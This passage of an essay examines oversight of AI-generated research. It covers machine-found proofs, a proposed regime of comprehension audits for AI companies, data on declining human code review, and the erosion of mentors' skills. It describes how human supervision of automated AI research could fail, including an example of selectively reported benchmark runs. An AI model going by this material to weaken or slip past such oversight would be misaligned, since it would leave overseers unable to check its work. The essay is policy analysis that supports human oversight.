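In experimental work, a mentor's understanding can provide part of that evidence. For example, a mentor who knew how the second-best method in Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study worked could have predicted that it would fail on coding tasks.

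Understanding can also come later. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced an opaque but valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important, and they might not have bothered. The early signs from the Riemann hypothesis are encouraging. Within five days of the release, a rewrite proved the same theorems in about 113,000 lines, roughly 150 times fewer than the original. A 265-page guide for human readers has also appeared, although it leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. But the Riemann hypothesis is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and most of the results in OpenAI's October release will attract far fewer readers.

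How much explanation is enough depends on the reader. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. An informal explanation might satisfy him when others need a rigorous proof. Similarly, an apprentice's sketch may be enough for a specialist but useless to a mentor from another field.

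### Examining the people who approve the work

A mentor who doesn't understand a result can still take limited responsibility for it, by stating who or what checked it and promising to correct any errors. That may be enough for a theorem, but it is much less reassuring for a change to a powerful AI system, because a correction may come too late.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that companies developing the most advanced AI should have to show that their staff understand what they approve. A comprehension audit would work like this:

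1. Independent auditors spend months inside the company and choose a contribution to examine, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change in how the company trains a model. They choose some contributions for their importance or because of signs of poor review, and others at random.
2. The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible.
3. They then call those people to a meeting of about ninety minutes, at too short notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The contributors may use software to find and display their work, but they have to analyse it and answer questions without AI.
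4. The auditors ask open questions and follow up on the answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer adequately. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it.
5. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

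The contributors can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime. The company may not punish individuals for failing.

How deeply the contributors must understand their work depends on the aspect:

| Required depth | Aspects of the work |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
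| Limited understanding | The model's inner workings, the root causes of its behaviour |

Bodkin and colleagues give the fictional example of a team whose software trains many versions of a model and automatically passes on the one with the best score. An auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early. The team leader says that the software leaves that run out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it instead replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could beat finished ones. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though someone had reviewed every change to the code.

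In their second example, an engineer sees an odd result on one benchmark, reruns the test and reports only the second result. When the auditors ask, the engineer can list the likely causes but cannot justify dropping the first run. The team still passes, because the engineer understands the analysis and can see what is wrong with it, though the auditors would recommend more rigour. Since an audit can pass flawed research, a mentor would still need a separate check on whether the result is correct.

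### How much review AI code receives

To find out whether people are paying less attention to code, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. In early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes.

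Most changes still got some review. Throughout the period, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share fell from roughly half to below 30%.

These figures suggest that reviewers are giving each line less attention, but not that they are working less. The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code as in 2024. If each line gets between a third and a half as many comments, total comments per contributor have stayed about the same or risen slightly. This calculation is rough because it combines a median for contributors with an average over all reviewed code.

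It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. Some changes without detectable AI use probably involved AI too, because many tools leave no trace. And a reviewer may understand code without commenting on it.

Some people inside the companies report that they understand less than they used to. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who searched Lean's kernel for bugs, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

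### The cost, and results that nobody can explain

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months. Not counting the auditors' initial training, it would take about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. If the teams would fail on 10% of contributions, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 45 audits.

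This is cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The pauses could cost much more, and a company that fears losing ground to competitors may press for easier audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want governments to require the audits eventually. Few university laboratories could afford two full-time auditors, but before an important paper goes out, a colleague could spend ninety minutes questioning the mentor, who would answer without AI.

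The audits might also improve work that the auditors never examine. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But accountability can be unfair. If a company expects its engineers to approve more code than anyone could read, they may take the blame for a system they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making the organisation responsible for fixing failures.

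A more basic objection is that such a rule would block good results just because no human can explain them yet. The tiers partly address this. Suppose an apprentice finds a training method that makes a model more honest, and nobody knows why it works. The team could still pass if it could explain what the method does, how the code carries it out, and how the experiments tested it. If nobody could follow the code, the team would fail, and the company would have to wait until someone understood the code or the apprentice rewrote it more simply.

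If auditors had applied the same standard to the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge might well have failed on the day he released his proof, and a pause would not have made the theorem more certain. The rule makes more sense for a change to an AI model, because no kernel can confirm that the change is safe and human understanding is one of the main protections. Bodkin and colleagues would consider dropping the human oversight requirement if a company had a strong safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe without that oversight.

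### Where future mentors will come from

A mentor may become less able to understand the work if an apprentice does most of it. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran randomised experiments on software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. On average, it did not make them significantly faster.

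Reading and debugging code are the skills a mentor needs to supervise an AI programmer. But the experiments tested people learning something new, so they are weaker evidence about experts who already have these skills. They also don't show the effects of working with AI for years.

The medallists' declaration raises the same concern about doctoral students. Supervisors often choose a student's problem mainly for the skills it will teach, and the medallists note that years of training also develop the ability to ask new questions. If an AI apprentice solves the problem first, or solves it for the student, the field may lose a future mathematician even though it gains a theorem. The decline would be easy to miss at first, because if supervisors work for thirty years, a field that trains no new ones for ten still has about two thirds of them. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns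 in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that established mathematicians could lose direct experience of mathematical understanding.

Nguyen replies that technology has often made valuable skills obsolete. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and now anyone can do it with GPS. This is a good reason not to preserve every skill. But sailors can trust GPS because they can keep checking its positions against known places, and because engineers understand and maintain the system. If nobody could supervise AI research, only other AI systems could fill the role of those engineers.

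People can also learn from working with AI. Fukui, a psychiatrist who had never used Lean, wrote a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted it without looking for the error and suggested formalising it. AI agents did most of the typing, but Fukui had to state each step separately, and by doing so he found that the last one depended on a claim he had never proved. He ended up understanding his own argument much better, though one motivated amateur is weak evidence about students in general.

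Students can also learn from problems that somebody has already solved. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, unaware that Euler had done so more than two centuries earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

| Sequence | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
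| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the nth powers always end in a constant row, equal to 1 × 2 × … × n. This did not prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better. An AI proof of the same theorem would not have stopped him from learning this.

It might remove a doctoral student's reason to try, since universities mostly reward new results. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who also responded to the declaration in Proofs and Prompts, blames the profession, which he says spent decades judging people by their publications and can hardly blame machines for becoming good at producing them. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) suggests giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", similar to the credit mathematicians have traditionally received for proving open problems. A student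 could then build a career on explaining a proof an apprentice had found, and would learn much of what a future mentor needs to know.
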